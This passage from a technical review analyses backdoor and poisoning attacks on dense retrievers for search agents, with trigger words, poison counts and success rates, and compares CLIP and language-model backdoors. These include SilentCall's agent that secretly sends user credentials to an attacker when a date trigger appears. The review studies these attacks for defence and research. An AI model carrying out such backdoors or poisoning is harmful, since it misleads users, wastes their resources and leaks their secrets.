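| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 to 71.1 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 52.2 |

Inserting the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without it, the backdoored retrievers stayed within two points of the originals.

The triggered scores on HotpotQA are similar, all between 24.7 and 26.6, and the other two attacks, at their strongest, lower F1 to between 25.9 and 28.1. These scores may be roughly what the agent can achieve from memory when its searches return nothing useful. That would also explain why TriviaQA scores stay higher, since a language model is more likely to have memorised a single well-known fact than a chain of two. Xu and colleagues don't report a run without search, which would test this explanation.

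In some selected examples, when a search was triggered, the agent reached its limit of five searches without giving an answer. In others, it gave a plausible but wrong answer. Asked which James Bond film had a title song by Rita Coolidge, it answered *Never Say Never Again* instead of *Octopussy*. A user is less likely to question a wrong answer like this than a failed search.

The main test lacks a control that runs the original retriever on questions with the trigger inserted. Adding "author" to a question about a helicopter might make any retriever perform worse, so some of the drop could come from the odd wording.

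### Ordinary questions that contain the trigger

A second test avoids this problem by inserting nothing into the questions. Xu and colleagues took 90 ordinary questions that already contained "author", such as "Who is the author of ...?", and compared the original and backdoored retrievers on the same wording, allowing up to three searches. The reported percentages imply 90 questions from each dataset.

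F1 was lower with the backdoored retrievers in every case. On HotpotQA, it fell by 34.7 points with E5 and 30.9 with Contriever. On TriviaQA, it fell by 15.8 points with E5 and 13.9 with Contriever. With E5 on HotpotQA, the number of exactly correct answers fell from 39 to 11. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the artificial wording of the main test, although 90 questions are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

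Users type the word "author" without any prompting, just as they make grammar mistakes, but it is rare enough that the backdoor barely changes average scores. The word appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, another dataset whose questions require several facts. If a service received a million questions like TriviaQA's, about 8,000 would trigger the backdoor, but a 15-point loss on those questions would lower the overall average by only 0.12 points. A developer would have to score the questions containing "author" separately to see the problem, and would have no particular reason to choose that word.

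A more frequent trigger does more harm but is easier to notice. If one question in ten contained "how" and those questions lost 20 points on average, the overall score would fall by two points. Xu and colleagues didn't test ordinary questions containing "how".

When inserted, "how" worked about as well as "##", which ordinary questions hardly ever contain. This is a little surprising, because clean pairs containing the trigger should weaken a backdoor, but the poisoned examples may have outnumbered them.

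### Repeating one existing document

In the second attack, a triggered question should return the same document however the agent changes its queries. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia text on Pavia Cathedral in Italy and used "author" as the trigger. The agent received three passages per search.

| Questions and retriever | Cathedral in every search, no trigger | Cathedral in every search, trigger | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger | Average searches, no trigger | Average searches, trigger |
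|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 2.2% | 100% | 57.0 | 28.1 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 2.1% | 99.8% | 56.6 | 26.5 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 2.0% | 100% | 71.2 | 48.7 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 1.7% | 99.9% | 71.5 | 46.3 | 1.61 | 2.56 |

The cathedral ranked first in more than 99.7% of the triggered searches. This is about as reliable as Clop and Teglia's backdoor, and it holds across several queries that the attacker didn't write. But the original question accompanies each of those queries, which makes the consistency less surprising.

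F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, about as much as in the attack that hides evidence. This is a large drop for a document that takes up only one of the three places. The likely reason is that moving the query's vector towards the cathedral also retrieves passages on similar subjects, such as other Italian churches, in place of those the agent needs. Xu and colleagues don't report what filled the other two places.

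Sometimes the agent took its answer from the cathedral's page. In selected examples, it identified the US president's helicopter and a Mexican racing driver as Leonardo da Vinci, whom the page mentions. Such answers are too absurd to deceive many users. An attacker would more likely promote a relevant but one-sided page, and the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would adopt such a page's view.

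The backdoored retrievers also returned the cathedral at least once for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, while the original retrievers never did. For most of the affected questions, the cathedral appeared in every search, which suggests that something in the question, perhaps a related word such as "writer", had activated the backdoor.

Counting which documents are retrieved most often might reveal this leak, and might also reveal Clop and Teglia's planted document. Looking for repeats within one search would work less well, because ordinary searches also return the same documents repeatedly. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 searches by a research agent and found that, from the eighth query onward, an average of only 3.9 of the top ten results were new.

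### Prolonging the search

The third attack is designed to keep the agent searching. Extra searches take time and cost money, and *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) counts such waste as harm even when the agent finishes its task.

The attacker can't control when the agent stops, so Xu and colleagues looked for passages that tend to come before another search. They trained a separate model on records of earlier searches, labeling passages from the last round of a completed search as signs of stopping and all others as signs of continuing. They used the model's scores to choose which passages the retriever should return for triggered questions. The results below compare triggered with untriggered questions for the same backdoored retriever. Context means the total text the agent has accumulated by the end.

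| Setting and questions | Searches | Context | Completion time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, HotpotQA | +16.4% | +13.5% | +6.2% | −12.6 |
| Low, TriviaQA | +24.9% | +19.9% | +27.0% | −9.1 |
| Medium, HotpotQA | +49.5% | +35.3% | +46.6% | −27.1 |
| Medium, TriviaQA | +72.3% | +56.0% | +64.2% | −20.4 |
| High, HotpotQA | +78.5% | +81.1% | +80.0% | −28.9 |
| High, TriviaQA | +87.9% | +86.8% | +125.9% | −24.0 |

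At the highest setting, the agent made 78% to 88% more searches per question. The average rose from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. The longest run took 33 searches, and only seven of the 2,000 triggered questions exceeded the agent's context budget of 16,384 tokens. The attack is therefore more an expensive nuisance than a way to shut down a service. The added cost could be much larger for research agents that normally make dozens of searches, if the percentages held for them.

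It isn't clear how much the stopping scores contributed. The cathedral attack lengthened searches by 35% to 59% without using them. The low setting used training passages with relatively high stopping scores, and the agent still searched longer. Useless evidence alone seems to make an agent keep searching. The high setting increased the effect, but it also used more targets and longer training than the others, so the increase can't be attributed to the scores alone.

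### If the agent sent only its own queries

All three attacks depend on the victim adopting the attacker's retriever. The risk is lasting because the backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data in the paper's own tests. Xu and colleagues also found that extra training before release can make the backdoor harder for existing detectors to find.

The attacker also has to know the collection, because the training passages come from it. This is easy with Wikipedia but much harder with a company's private files. Hiding evidence probably depends least on this knowledge, since any irrelevant passage will work.

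The experiments also used only one small agent. A stronger agent might ignore a retrieved passage about a cathedral when the question is about helicopters, but it would still lack the evidence it needed.

The easiest assumption for a developer to change is that the retriever receives the original question with every query. Liu and colleagues include the question because it helps the retriever select passages that will be useful for the final answer, but the benefit is small. In *Agentic-R*, removing it lowered the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets from 42.26% to 41.57%. *SmartSearch* (2026) describes an agent whose search tool returns passages for the query the agent writes.

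Xu and colleagues didn't test their backdoors with agents that search repeatedly. The outcome would depend on whether the agent copies the trigger into its own queries. In *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues compared users' questions with the queries that small search agents wrote to answer them. The agents' queries had 25% to 50% fewer question words such as "how" and "who". About 5% of the agents' queries contained spelling mistakes, compared with 16% of the users' questions.

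A trigger such as "how" would therefore often disappear, and "##" would probably almost never survive. The grammar mistakes that Long and colleagues used as triggers could also be lost, because an agent that rewrites a question changes it in much the same way as the paraphrasing that defeated their attack. "Author" might survive in a query about who wrote a book, but not when someone has inserted it into an unrelated question. A topic such as Alzheimer's disease should survive best, since the agent can hardly search for an answer without naming the disease.

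Even if a trigger appears in the agent's first query, it may be missing from later ones. Pezzuti and colleagues found that queries written for the same HotpotQA question had an average word overlap of 35%. With so little overlap, the cathedral would almost certainly no longer appear in every search, and the agent would have a chance to recover. But if the agent had failed to identify Ballard in the first search, a later one would help only if the agent went back to the novel.

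## How many poisoned pairs text retrievers have needed

Published attacks on retrievers have used from about a hundred to tens of thousands of poisoned pairs. Researchers chose most of these numbers themselves, and none of the studies below set out to find the smallest number that works. An attack that worked with 2,750 poisoned pairs, for example, might also have worked with 300.

### What each study used

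In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained retrievers to return false passages when a query contained either a rare string such as "cf" or an ordinary phrase such as "Can you tell me?". GPT-4 wrote the false passages, and the researchers planted five for each poisoned query.

| Study and training data | Clean pairs | Poisoned pairs | Training poisoning rate | Planted passages | Trigger | Result |
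|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, TREC (smallest set) | 880 | 220 | 20% | 10,000 | Grammar mistakes | ASR@5 of 8.79% |
| Long and colleagues, SQuAD (largest set) | 56,100 | 14,000 | 20% | 10,000 | Grammar mistakes | ASR@5 of 52.22% |
| Clop and Teglia | Not given | Not given | Not given | 1 | A topic | ASR@1 of 97% to 100% |
| Cheng and colleagues, WebQuestions | 2,722 queries | 180 queries | 6.2% of queries | 900 | Rare strings | Attacker's answer in 67% to 80% of outputs |
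| Cheng and colleagues, Natural Questions | 58,293 queries | 1,200 queries | 2.0% of queries | 6,000 | Rare strings | Attacker's answer in 77% to 90% of outputs |
| Xu and colleagues, repeated document | 27,500 | 2,750 | 9.1% | 0 | "author" | Target in every search for at least 99.8% of questions |
| Sun and colleagues, code | 360,000 to 390,000 | 21,000 to 49,000 | 5% to 12% | 1 marked function per query | Words such as "file" | ASR@5 of 1.58% |
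| Li and colleagues, code | 379,000 to 386,000 | 26,000 to 33,000 | 6.3% to 8.0% | 10 | "given", "file" or "get" | ASR@5 of 37% to 51% |

The last column mixes several measures, so it can't be used to rank the attacks. The counts for Long and colleagues follow from the 20% rate and the size of each question set. The counts for the two code studies are rougher estimates. They assume that both teams trained on the 412,178 Python pairs that Li and colleagues describe, and that the trigger words are as common in the training data as in the queries overall.

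The smallest number of poisoned queries behind a strong result is 180, on WebQuestions, but these probably amount to 900 pairs because each query has five false passages as positives. If each clean query has one positive, counting pairs instead of queries raises the training poisoning rate from 6.2% to about 25%. On Natural Questions, the same calculation raises it from 2.0% to 9.3%, close to the rate that Xu and colleagues used.

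Cheng and colleagues also made the association easy to learn. When the trigger was a rare string, they inserted it three times, in the query and in its passages. GPT-4 wrote the passages to fit the query while supporting a false answer, so they are neither clean-label nor mismatched in the usual sense. However, the poisoned queries serve several backdoors, with different false answers for "who", "where" and "when" questions, so each backdoor had fewer than 180 poisoned queries.

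### The two smallest percentages

The 0.048% in Long and colleagues' abstract and the 0.05% in Li and colleagues' abstract are not in the table above because both are corpus poisoning rates. Long and colleagues' training poisoning rate was about 400 times as high as their corpus rate, and Li and colleagues' was 140 to 180 times as high. Someone who mistook 0.048% for a training rate would expect an attack on 500,000 training pairs to need 240 poisoned ones, whereas the training rate Long and colleagues used would give 100,000.

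In another test, Li and colleagues separated the two rates by keeping the poisoned training data for the trigger "file" the same and changing only the number of vulnerable functions planted in the collection.

| Planted functions | Corpus poisoning rate | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 12.22% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 31.31% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 50.04% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 60.59% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 72.16% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 82.65% |

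All six results depend on the same 26,000 or so altered training pairs. Once the retriever has a backdoor, an attacker can do harm by planting very little, but that small amount does not measure how much poisoned training data was needed to create the backdoor.

### More poison doesn't always help

Only Long and colleagues report how a backdoor's effect on ordinary text retrieval changes with the amount of poisoned data. They trained retrievers on WebQuestions, which has about 2,400 pairs, with 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 50% of the pairs poisoned. That is about 120, 240, 360, 480, 600, 720 and 1,200 poisoned pairs.

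The attack success rate rose as the poisoned share of the data increased to 15%, stopped rising between 15% and 30%, and was highest at 50%. The main experiments used 20%, so 15% would probably have worked about as well. Long and colleagues add that poisoning half the data would be easy to detect.

They don't explain the flat stretch. One possible explanation is that clean-label pairs push one another away when they share a batch. On average, a query's 127 in-batch negatives include 19 poisoned passages at a poisoning rate of 15% and 38 at 30%. But the attack was strongest at 50%, where they include about 64, so this can't be the full explanation.

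Chance is another possible explanation. In the small test collection, ASR@5 at the 20% rate was 6.59%, or roughly 130 of 2,000 test questions. Sampling error alone could move that figure by about one percentage point in either direction, and training from a different random seed could move it further. Long and colleagues don't mention repeating the runs.

The curve also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of their share, because the training set stayed the same size and both rose together. Meanwhile, the number of clean pairs fell from about 2,280 to 1,200. The smallest number of poisoned pairs tested was 120, so the curve doesn't show what 50 or ten would do.

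### From percentages to counts

If a developer fine-tunes a retriever on 500,000 pairs, the published results give two very different estimates of how many an attacker would have to poison, depending on whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned pairs stays the same in the larger set.

| Study | Poisoned pairs if the rate carries over | Poisoned pairs if the count carries over |
|---|---|---|
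| Long and colleagues, WebQuestions | 100,000 | 480 |
| Xu and colleagues | 45,500 | 2,750 |
| Cheng and colleagues, WebQuestions (queries) | 31,000 | 180 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Natural Questions (queries) | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Sun and colleagues | 25,000 to 60,000 | 21,000 to 49,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 31,000 to 40,000 | 26,000 to 33,000 |

The two columns match only for the code studies, whose training sets were already close to 500,000 pairs. For the 180 queries on WebQuestions, they differ by a factor of about 170. An outsider might contribute a few hundred pairs to a public dataset, but contributing 31,000 would be much harder.

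Neither column is safe to rely on. If the earlier argument from the loss is right, the attacker mainly competes with clean pairs whose queries contain the trigger. If "author" is as common in the training queries as in TriviaQA (0.8% of questions), it would appear in about 220 of the 27,500 clean pairs in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, and in about 4,000 pairs of a 500,000-pair training set. An attacker who had to outnumber the clean pairs in the larger set would need about 4,000 poisoned ones, which lies between the two estimates. If the trigger never occurs in clean queries, the number of poisoned pairs needed might not grow with the training set at all. This is a rough guess, since it rests on that argument's simplifying assumptions.

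Wan and colleagues' attack on code search provides some evidence that these clean pairs matter. The attack became much weaker when just a quarter of the "file" pairs stayed clean.

A larger dataset also makes poisoned pairs less frequent during training. With 2,750 poisoned pairs among 500,000, a batch of 128 contains fewer than one on average, compared with about 12 at a poisoning rate of 9.1%. The model would then train on many clean pairs between one poisoned pair and the next, which might partly undo the poisoning. For clean-label pairs, the lower rate could help the attacker, since poisoned pairs would less often serve as negatives for one another.

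### What changes the number needed

The type of negatives used in training has the best-documented effect on how many poisoned pairs are needed. In tests by Long and colleagues, 480 poisoned pairs were plenty when the retriever was trained with only hard negatives, but far too few with only in-batch negatives.

The kind of poisoned pair seems to matter at least as much as the number. Qi and colleagues came close to testing the effect of the kind alone by comparing matching and mismatched pairs, but only for code search. None of the studies of ordinary text makes the same comparison.

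A rough comparison between studies supports this. Xu and colleagues trained their retriever on 2,750 mismatched examples for two epochs (passes through the data), so it processed about 5,500 such examples in all, counting repeats. Long and colleagues followed Karpukhin and colleagues' schedule, which runs for up to 40 epochs on the larger question sets. On SQuAD, their retriever could therefore have processed up to 560,000 clean-label poisoned pairs, counting repeats, and the backdoor still worked only about half the time. But Xu and colleagues could adjust the attack's weight in training, and they had only one document to promote.

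It is less clear whether a rare trigger needs fewer pairs than a common one. Xu and colleagues used 2,752 poisoned examples for each of three triggers in the attack that hides evidence, and all three did similar damage. These results don't rule out an effect of rarity, because with 9.1% of the data poisoned, all three backdoors may already have been about as strong as they could get. Any difference would be easier to see with far fewer examples.

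Sun and colleagues reject rare words as triggers, arguing that poisoning requires a certain number of samples, though they don't say how many. Their argument applies only to attackers who alter existing pairs without adding new ones, because few existing pairs contain a rare word. Attackers who add their own pairs benefit from a rare trigger, since few clean pairs contain it and compete with the poisoned ones.

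No study in the table varies the number of epochs alone. Sun and colleagues trained CodeBERT for four epochs and CodeT5 for one. Marked functions rose from the middle of the ranking to the top 10–16% with CodeBERT and the top 8–10% with CodeT5. One epoch was evidently enough for the attack's usual modest effect, but because the models differ, the comparison can't show what extra epochs add.

The model probably matters as well. Qi and colleagues' full attack, which also changes the training procedure, reached an ASR@5 of nearly 100% on the two small models and 81% to 98% on two models already trained on large amounts of code.

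None of these studies compares training towards one target passage with training towards many while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues planted between one and 100 functions, but they did so after training, so their test doesn't make this comparison either.

### An experiment that would find the minimum

None of these studies varies the number of poisoned pairs and the size of the training set independently. Long and colleagues come closest, with five question sets of different sizes, but the sets also differ in the kind and length of questions. We therefore don't know the minimum number of poisoned pairs needed to backdoor a text retriever, or whether it grows with the training set.

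A fairly simple experiment could answer both questions. Researchers would draw training sets of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pairs from the same source. They would add 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 mismatched pairs to each set, all targeting one planted passage and containing a trigger absent from the clean data. They would keep the retriever, the negatives and the number of epochs the same, so that training used each poisoned pair equally often. Repeating each combination five times with different random starts would take 105 runs.

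The minimum could then be the smallest number of poisoned pairs at which at least half of new queries with the trigger return the planted passage in the top five. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the minimum should be about the same for all three training sets. If it depends on their share of the training set, the minimum should be 100 times as large for the largest set as for the smallest, and 3,000 poisoned pairs might not be enough for the largest set. The runs without poison would show how often the planted passage appears by chance.

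A second round would vary the number of clean pairs that contain the trigger from zero to several thousand, while keeping the size of the training set fixed. This would test whether the attacker has to outnumber those pairs or only needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs. Repeating a few of the runs with clean-label poisoned pairs, and with only in-batch negatives, would show how much the minimum depends on the attacker's choice of poisoned pairs and the developer's choice of negatives.

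Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Li and colleagues trained on about 412,000 pairs for up to six epochs on a single consumer graphics card, and most of the runs proposed here would be smaller.

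## What image–text models and language models suggest about poison counts

Experiments on text retrievers don't settle whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned pairs or a certain share of the training data. Researchers have tested this more directly on image–text models and language models.

CLIP, the best-known image–text model, closely resembles a dense retriever. It has one encoder for images and one for captions, and it trains on captioned images with a contrastive loss and in-batch negatives. It can search for images by treating captions as queries and images as passages. Language models have less in common with retrievers because they learn to predict the next piece of text, without negatives or vector matching. But researchers have used them for the most careful tests of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training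 data.

### Three images in 3 million

The idea that a handful of poisoned pairs can be enough for an attack goes back to Carlini and Terzis, who trained CLIP models from scratch on 3 million captioned images from the internet. They ran two attacks, and the easier one needed fewer poisoned pairs.

In the targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model put one particular image in a wrong category by pairing that exact image with captions about the category, such as ones that mention basketball. With three such pairs among the 3 million, or 0.0001% of the data, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. It uses no trigger. The test image is the poisoned image itself, which the model had already processed 90 times, because training made 30 passes through the three pairs. The equivalent for a retriever would be to make one exact query return a chosen passage.

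The backdoor attack has to work on images the model has never seen. Its trigger is a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the picture. Carlini and Terzis put the patch on 300 different images, 0.01% of the data, and paired them with captions about the attacker's category. The attack succeeded about 50% of the time and needed 100 times as many pairs as the targeted attack did for a similar success rate.

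The introduction to *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* credits Carlini and Terzis with making a model misclassify a backdoored image by corrupting a millionth of the data, but that figure is for their attack without a trigger.

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the training set while keeping the number of patched images fixed. To save computation, they measured how similar the vectors of patched images became to one another instead of how often the attack succeeded. With 300 patched images, this similarity stayed about the same from 50,000 training images to 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 patched images, it stayed about the same up to 1 million training images but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. In this test, clean data therefore diluted the backdoor only when there were few poisoned examples. This measure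 is limited for retrieval because triggered queries must move close to the attacker's passage, not just to one another.

The targeted attack fits the count explanation less well. Three poisoned pairs in a set of 3 million images succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 pairs in a different set of 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger set isn't much harder to poison, but if only the count mattered, 15 pairs should have done better than three. The two sets differ in content, and chance may explain part of the gap because each result comes from just 32 models.

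### Searching for sheep and finding an aeroplane

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) attacked image search, a task closer to text retrieval. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model for ten epochs on about 161,000 image–caption pairs, made from about 32,000 images with roughly five captions each. They added 125 mismatched pairs, 0.08% of the data, each joining a caption about sheep to the same photograph of an aeroplane. The trigger is a topic, as in Clop and Teglia's experiments, so a caption about lambs can also set off the backdoor.

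For new captions about sheep, the aeroplane appeared in the top five results 92.8% of the time, compared with 3.2% for randomly chosen captions. But the model searched only about 500 images, so reaching the top five was much easier than it would be among millions of passages. In a second test, with 1,420 poisoned pairs among almost 600,000, a photograph of a dog ranked in the top ten of 3,900 images for 78.4% of captions about boats.

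Yang and colleagues also used the same numbers of poisoned pairs to link each topic to a whole class of images instead of one photograph. This was harder because the test images were new to the model. A dog photograph reached the top ten for only 51.6% of the boat captions, even though any of 50 dog photographs would have counted. This suggests that promoting one fixed passage takes fewer poisoned pairs than promoting a whole kind of passage, but studies of text retrievers have not made this comparison.

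Poisoning even fewer pairs, about 50 (a rate of 0.03%), moved the highest-ranked aeroplane image for captions about sheep from a baseline of 51st place to around sixth on average.

The researchers also froze one encoder at a time. When they trained only the text encoder, which corresponds to Clop and Teglia's set-up, a new aeroplane photograph reached the top five for 75% of sheep captions, averaged over five runs. When they trained both encoders, this rose to 86%. Freezing the image encoder, which encodes the searched items, therefore weakened this attack slightly but did not prevent it.

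Yang and colleagues cut the larger dataset to a half and then to a quarter, keeping the poisoning rate at 0.24%, and found no relation between dataset size and attack success. The number of poisoned pairs must have fallen from 1,420 to about 355, which should have weakened the backdoor if only the count mattered. The attack may have kept working because the poisoned share of all the data stayed the same, or because the number of clean captions about boats fell by the same factor, leaving the poisoned pairs with less to compete with. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

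Filtering may also reduce the number of an attacker's pairs that reach training. When Yang and colleagues used a separate CLIP model to remove pairs whose image and caption had very different vectors, the top-ten rate for aeroplanes fell from 93.6% to 1.6%.

The noisy-alignment study reports a similar count but misstates the percentage. Its attack put a patch on 250 of 50,000 training images and succeeded 100% of the time. The paper calls this "merely 0.05%" of the training data, but it is 0.5%. In Carlini and Terzis's training set of 3 million images, 0.05% would be 1,500 poisoned images and 0.5% would be 15,000. Both are far more than the 300 they used to reach a 50% success rate.

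The 100% result comes from mismatched pairs, in which patched images of unrelated things had captions about the target category. With clean-label pairs, in which the patched images showed the target, the rate was 87.1%. This gap is much smaller than the one Qi and colleagues found in code search. A likely reason is that this model was trained from scratch. At the start of training, it had not learned to match any pair, so even a clean-label pair had a large weight in the loss.

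### Language models and the 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest test of whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random tokens followed a trigger string. A backdoored model should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

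With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The larger models were trained on more text, but they might also have learned from fewer examples, which would hide any dilution by clean text. To check this, the researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about as well, so the number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their share of the training text over this fourfold range.

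Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to how an attacker would poison a retriever. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. It implies that the hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about five, from 32 to 37. Both numbers are well below the range in the experiments, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

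The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, made a much larger difference. With 1,000 examples in total, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An outside attacker usually could not control this setting.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. But for every poisoned example, the training set also contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, and these refusals compete most directly with the backdoor. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated data barely dilutes a backdoor, but it doesn't show what happens when refusals outnumber poisoned examples.

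The number of poisoned examples needed can also depend on how they are spread across training batches. When Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, planting the backdoor took more poisoned examples in total if they were concentrated in a few batches. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of update steps on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them.

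### A backdoor that needed 750 examples

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues reported a much higher threshold in *SilentCall* (September 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to work as a software agent that secretly sends the user's credentials to an attacker when the date in its instructions falls in 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

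No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, the backdoor's success rate rose fairly steadily with the share of poisoned data, apart from one dip. The backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15%, in 46% of those between 25% and 35%, in 35% of those between 35% and 45%, in 85% of those between 55% and 65%, and in all four above 65%. Their conclusion that the count matters and the share doesn't is therefore too strong, as is their claim that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend. The effects of count and share are hard to separate here because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the share rose mainly when the count did.

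The better evidence that the count matters is that runs with few poisoned examples but a high share of them failed. However, some of these runs may have failed for lack of training. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with less data had fewer update steps. Training on 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples took only about 97 steps, compared with about 400 for the full dataset.

The threshold isn't sharp either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

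Clean data had a clearer effect on how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of 27 fired that rarely when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones. A retriever with the same problem would return the attacker's passage for ordinary queries, as Long and colleagues' retriever often did when it trained only on hard negatives.

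### Which differences matter for a text retriever

The table lists the smallest numbers of poisoned examples that had a substantial effect in these experiments. The true minimum could be lower in some of them.

| Experiment | Training | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one image | From scratch | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% success |
| Carlini and Terzis, patch | From scratch | 300 | 0.01% | 50% success |
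| Yang and colleagues, one photograph | Fine-tuning | 125 | 0.08% | In the top five for 93% of captions |
| *Noisy Alignment*, patch | From scratch | 250 | 0.5% | 100% success |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | From scratch | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, German answers | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Over 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, stolen credentials | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 24% to 56% | Often at least 90% success |

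Models that have already learned their task still seem vulnerable to backdoors when they are fine-tuned. In the noisy-alignment study, attacks succeeded 99% and 100% of the time on two fine-tuned image–text models, compared with 93.1% on one trained from scratch. The models also differed in design, so the small gap is weak evidence that fine-tuned models are more vulnerable.

The number of passes over the training data probably matters more. Carlini and Terzis's models processed the 300 patched images a total of 9,000 times. A developer who trains on a billion pairs in a single pass would use each poisoned pair only once, so 300 poisoned pairs would have much less opportunity to change the model. However, Yang and colleagues' attack already worked well after one or two epochs, when the model had processed the 125 poisoned pairs a total of at most 250 times.

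Larger batches keep the pull of a poisoned pair strong for longer because they give each pair more negatives. Carlini and Terzis trained with batches of 1,024, which give each pair 1,023 negatives, compared with 127 in a batch of 128. If all the negatives are equally easy and τ = 0.05, the pull falls to half its full strength when the positive's similarity exceeds the negatives' by 0.35 in the larger batch and 0.24 in the smaller one. But larger batches also weaken the poison's effect by averaging each poisoned pair with more clean ones and giving the model fewer update steps per pass.

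A patch is an unusually easy trigger to learn because it looks the same every time and appears in no clean image, so no clean pair counteracts it. The closest equivalent in text is a rare string. Words such as "author", by contrast, also appear in clean queries, and a topic or a grammar mistake can take many forms.

Carlini and Terzis measured the effect of such variation by placing the patch at random positions in the training images. With 75 patched images, random placement had almost no effect, while placement in a fixed corner had a clear one. Above about 300 images, random placement worked better. By analogy, a trigger that varies in wording may need more examples before it works, though a retriever could respond differently to that kind of variation.

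The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the model has to learn. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent had to write a long, exact command alongside its normal work, but only in one particular year. Its clean training conversations were of the same kind, with an earlier date. A retriever that promotes one passage only has to move some queries towards a fixed point, which seems closer to Yang and colleagues' aeroplane task than to writing a secret command. This is a reason to expect a threshold below 750, though the comparison doesn't establish what the threshold is.

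### Count matters more until the competition grows

When the clean data is unrelated to the trigger, the evidence suggests that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training set. Carlini and Terzis enlarged the training set 60-fold and found no clear loss of effect from 300 poisoned images. Souly and colleagues enlarged theirs 100-fold in fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned examples needed changed little. Retrievers would plausibly behave the same way, because clean pairs without the trigger mostly affect how the retriever handles other queries.

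If the trigger is rare, the published counts for text retrievers are therefore more useful than the published rates for estimating how many poisoned examples an attack on a larger training set would need. However, Carlini and Terzis's result with 75 images suggests that the lowest counts may stop working in very large training sets.

Common triggers could behave differently, because a larger training set also contains more clean queries with the trigger. If the attacker needs more poisoned pairs to counter those queries, the attack's success will seem to depend on the poisoned share of the training set. This would reconcile Yang and colleagues' results with the others, but nobody has tested it by varying only the number of clean pairs that contain the trigger.

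The figure of 250 has no special meaning for retrievers. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a short query and a passage of 100 words. The number of documents needed also changed more than fourfold with the learning rate, and was over eight times as high for stealing credentials as for answering in German. A developer can't treat 250 or 750 as a safe limit, since about 50 mismatched pairs were enough to bring images of aeroplanes close to the top of a search for sheep.

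## Whether the backdoor survives further training

Developers who download a backdoored retriever will often fine-tune it on their own clean data. Companies that train their own retrievers usually do so in several stages, and only one may include the poisoned pairs. In either case, the attack fails if later training removes the backdoor. In the most direct test so far, Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored retriever on clean pairs for up to 30 more epochs, and the attack remained about as harmful as before. This result may not be typical, because further training has usually weakened ordinary backdoors in language models and image–text models much more.

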